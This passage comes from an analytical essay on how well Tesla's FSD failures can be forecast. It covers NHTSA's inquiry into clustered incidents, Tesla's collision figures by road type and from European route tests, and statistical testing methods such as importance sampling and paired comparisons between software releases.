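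If 25 incidents fell at random on 300,000 junctions with traffic lights, the chance that any two would share a junction would be about 0.1 percent. The real chance is higher, because busy junctions have more incidents of every kind and the authorities may have looked harder in Joppa once they knew of a case there. Still, something about the Joppa junction, such as the position of its signals, probably made FSD fail there more often than elsewhere.

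A driver who knew this could have taken over before the junction, even though the file gives no count of clean passes and therefore no failure rate.

The forecast also soon went out of date. NHTSA says Tesla has since acted to address the issue at the intersection, but does not describe what the company changed. A new release would have replaced the weights everywhere, while a map correction could have changed the car's input at that intersection without changing the version number.

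NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a December letter to Tesla, asks for the data needed to tell these cases apart. It requests the FSD version, the version of the map data at that location, the exact coordinates and the local time for each incident, as well as the monthly miles driven with FSD engaged. NHTSA could use these figures to compare releases, but not to calculate a failure rate for one junction.

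By then the number of complaints alone had risen to 62. EVMagz points out that NHTSA did not disclose where the newly reported incidents happened, so outsiders cannot check whether they cluster too. Ott (2026) reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the agency later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer.

### What Tesla's European evidence can break down

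Tesla's European evidence page reports collisions in North America by type of road, both for FSD and for people driving Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The table shows major collisions per million miles from January to October 2025.

| Type of road | FSD | Manual driving | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 63% | 46% |
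| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 22% | 33% |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 4% | 11% |
| All roads | 0.200 | 0.507 | 100% | 100% |

FSD's overall collision rate is 61 percent lower than that of manual drivers, but FSD drives a larger share of its miles on highways, where everybody crashes less. If FSD kept its rate on each type of road but drove the same mix as the manual drivers, the fleet formula gives 0.262 collisions per million miles, or 48 percent lower than the manual rate. Road mix therefore accounts for a good part of the apparent advantage, but not most of it.

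The same correction is impossible for weather and light. Tesla states that it cannot currently divide its fleet data by traffic density, weather, time of day or difficulty of the situation, so the earlier glare example can't be filled in with real numbers from this source. If drivers tend to switch FSD off in heavy rain, its record will look better than if they left it on.

Tesla also reports about one million test miles in Europe without a collision due to FSD. At the rates it gives for European manual drivers on the same mix of roads, human drivers would average only about 0.25 major collisions over that distance and would have a 78 percent chance of having none.

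The repeated drives on fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025 are more useful for forecasting. Trained drivers completed 611 runs with more than 230,000 tests, such as handling a traffic light or a roundabout. A test counted as failed if the driver took over. FSD passed 99.2 percent of 73,230 tests at intersections, 97.5 percent of 34,024 at traffic lights and 92.9 percent of 2,707 at stop signs. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical.

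The results include separate tables for rain and daytime, each with six unlabelled sets of figures, apparently one per city. At traffic lights, 2.0 percent of tests in rain failed, against 2.5 percent in all other weather. Daytime failure rates at traffic lights differed far more between cities, at 4.1 percent in one and 0.6 percent in another. For these tests, knowing the city would have improved a forecast more than knowing whether it was raining, although the safety drivers may also have been quicker to take over in some cities.

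In one city, FSD failed 26 of 113 daytime tests at highway exits, compared with none of 507 in the other five cities. The counts suggest that the route in that city had one exit and passed it once per run. If so, FSD handled the same exit properly on 87 drives and failed on 26. Tesla does not separate the results by release, so an update during those six months could explain some of the difference.

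Tesla's summary gives a pass rate of at least 92 percent for all types of interaction and all conditions, which is true only of the totals. In individual cities, the rate fell to 77 percent at highway exits and to 72 percent for staying out of bus lanes in rain.

The stated confidence intervals are also too narrow. They are calculated as if each test were independent, but the 34,024 traffic-light tests came from 611 drives past many of the same lights. Tesla describes the intervals as exact and conservative, but for two passes in two tests it gives a lower limit of 34 percent, while the exact method gives 16 percent. Tesla's figure matches the Wilson interval, an approximation that is less conservative with small samples.

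### Forecasting from fewer trials

Engineers can load a bridge at a few points and infer how the rest will behave, because strain changes smoothly from one point to the next. Böhme cites an argument by Rushby that software lacks this continuity, so tested cases give little reason to trust untested ones. Learned controllers fall between bridges and conventional software, because their commands jump only at decision boundaries.

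*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes a test that relies on this partial continuity. If a car passes one case, such as another car cutting in at a certain distance, that counts as evidence that it would pass similar cases. The harder the case, the smaller the range of similar cases it covers. The method uses these ranges to calculate how many cases a car must pass before an assessor can be confident that it would not fail in the untested cases between them.

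The saving depends on how large those ranges are, and a network can have a boundary where nobody expects one. The method also assumes that a passed case contains no hidden failure, but in the curve test, Car 2 warned its driver early in five of ten runs of the same case. When a controller varies that much between runs, testers have to repeat each case before counting it as passed.

If engineers know roughly where failures occur, they can concentrate their tests there. Suppose dangerous starting conditions make up 0.1 percent of driving. Only about three of 3,000 randomly chosen tests would start in those conditions. An engineer can instead take half of the tests from the dangerous conditions and give each of those a weight of about 0.002 to correct for the oversampling. If 300 of the 1,500 fail, the overall failure probability comes to 0.2 × 0.001, or 1 in 5,000.

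This technique is called importance sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies it to adaptive cruise control. The method first learns which starting conditions tend to end in a failure to brake in time. It then draws some tests from those conditions and some from normal driving, and calculates an upper limit on the failure probability. Cruise control has few enough variables that the result can be checked by calculation. That check is much harder for a small drone, the other system in the study, and would be harder still for a camera network.

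Boundary profiles such as those from the narrowing-gap tests can serve the same purpose. In the 2.80-metre example, the controller stops on 16 percent of passes at a gap of 2.85 metres. If parked cars on a street leave 2.85 metres on one day in ten and 3 metres on the others, the controller will stop on about 1.6 percent of passes. To calculate this figure, the engineer needs measurements of how people park as well as the boundary profile.

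None of these methods covers a kind of situation that the tests never included. Böhme borrows an estimate for this from ecology, where researchers count species they have seen only once:

chance that the next test shows something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

If an engineer sorts 2,000 drives by situation and finds 14 situations that occurred only once, the next drive has roughly a 0.7 percent chance of bringing a new situation. If no drive has failed so far, this is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next drive will fail. The estimate depends on how finely the engineer sorts the drives: it is 100 percent if they are sorted by exact camera input, because every drive is then unique, and it soon falls to zero if they are sorted only into "wet" and "dry".

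Replaying a logged drive with altered inputs also shows how close the controller came to a different decision. If a pass went well by only a tiny margin, the next one may not, and a count of clean passes would miss that risk. Outsiders can rarely run these replays because manufacturers keep the logs and the software to themselves. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents then in NHTSA's visibility inquiry were redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

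Two releases can be compared much more precisely if they are run on the same cases. Suppose the old release fails 40 of 1,000 cases and the new one fails 30. If the engineer had used different cases for each, chance could easily explain the difference. With the same cases, the engineer might find that both releases fail 28, only the old one fails another 12, and only the new one fails another 2. If the releases were equally good, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 77 comparisons. The engineer can also use the two new failures to see where the update made things worse.

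A car could also warn its driver when conditions are unfamiliar. Suppose they are unfamiliar 1 percent of the time, and a detector recognises 90 percent of these moments but also gives a false alarm in 2 percent of familiar ones. Only 31 percent of its warnings would be correct, and drivers might ignore them. The detector would also miss failures in ordinary conditions, and nothing in NHTSA's file suggests that the Joppa junction looked unusual.

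Every method depends on correct records of failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers software that can miss something real or react to something that isn't there. It derives the lowest confidence an assessor can justify, both when the records distinguish these errors and when they don't. The distinction matters for a braking system because missing a pedestrian and stopping unnecessarily require opposite corrections.

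### Fleet averages and human drivers

An insurer or a regulator comparing total harm may need only a reliable fleet average, not forecasts for separate contexts. The average is also easier to measure than hundreds of separate rates. In Tesla's figures, FSD has a lower major-collision rate than manual driving on every type of road, so a different mix of those roads would not reverse the comparison.

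But an average applies only to the mix of driving that produced it. FSD's overall rate of 0.200 major collisions per million miles is a third of the rate for someone who drives only on local streets. The average also doesn't help a driver decide when to supervise most closely. A driver who knows that failures concentrate in low sun can take over for those few minutes, but one who knows only the average would have to be equally alert for the whole drive.

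Another objection is that human drivers vary too. The same person may brake early on Monday and late on Friday, and we issue licences without predicting what a driver will do at each junction. This is a good argument against treating variation itself as a fault, and for judging a release by its failure rates, as we do with people, rather than by whether it behaves exactly the same way each time.

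Comparing a release to a human driver is misleading when many cars run it, because their errors can cluster. Suppose 10,000 human drivers pass a confusing traffic light every day, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of misreading it. About ten will misread it each day, at scattered times. A release could produce the same daily total by failing only while the sun is directly behind the light, in ten cars one after another. This is far more dangerous for anyone crossing at that moment. However, an engineer who finds the cause can correct it in every car at once.

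Human drivers' collision rates are also steadier from year to year. Between 2024 and 2025, the rate of minor collisions among manual drivers in Tesla's data changed by between −6 and +2 percent, depending on the type of road. The rate for FSD hardly changed on highways but fell by 40 to 43 percent on the other three types. Tesla attributes the improvement to FSD becoming safer and more reliable, though changes in where and when people used it could have contributed. Either way, except on highways, the 2024 rates would have predicted the 2025 rates much better for manual drivers than for FSD.
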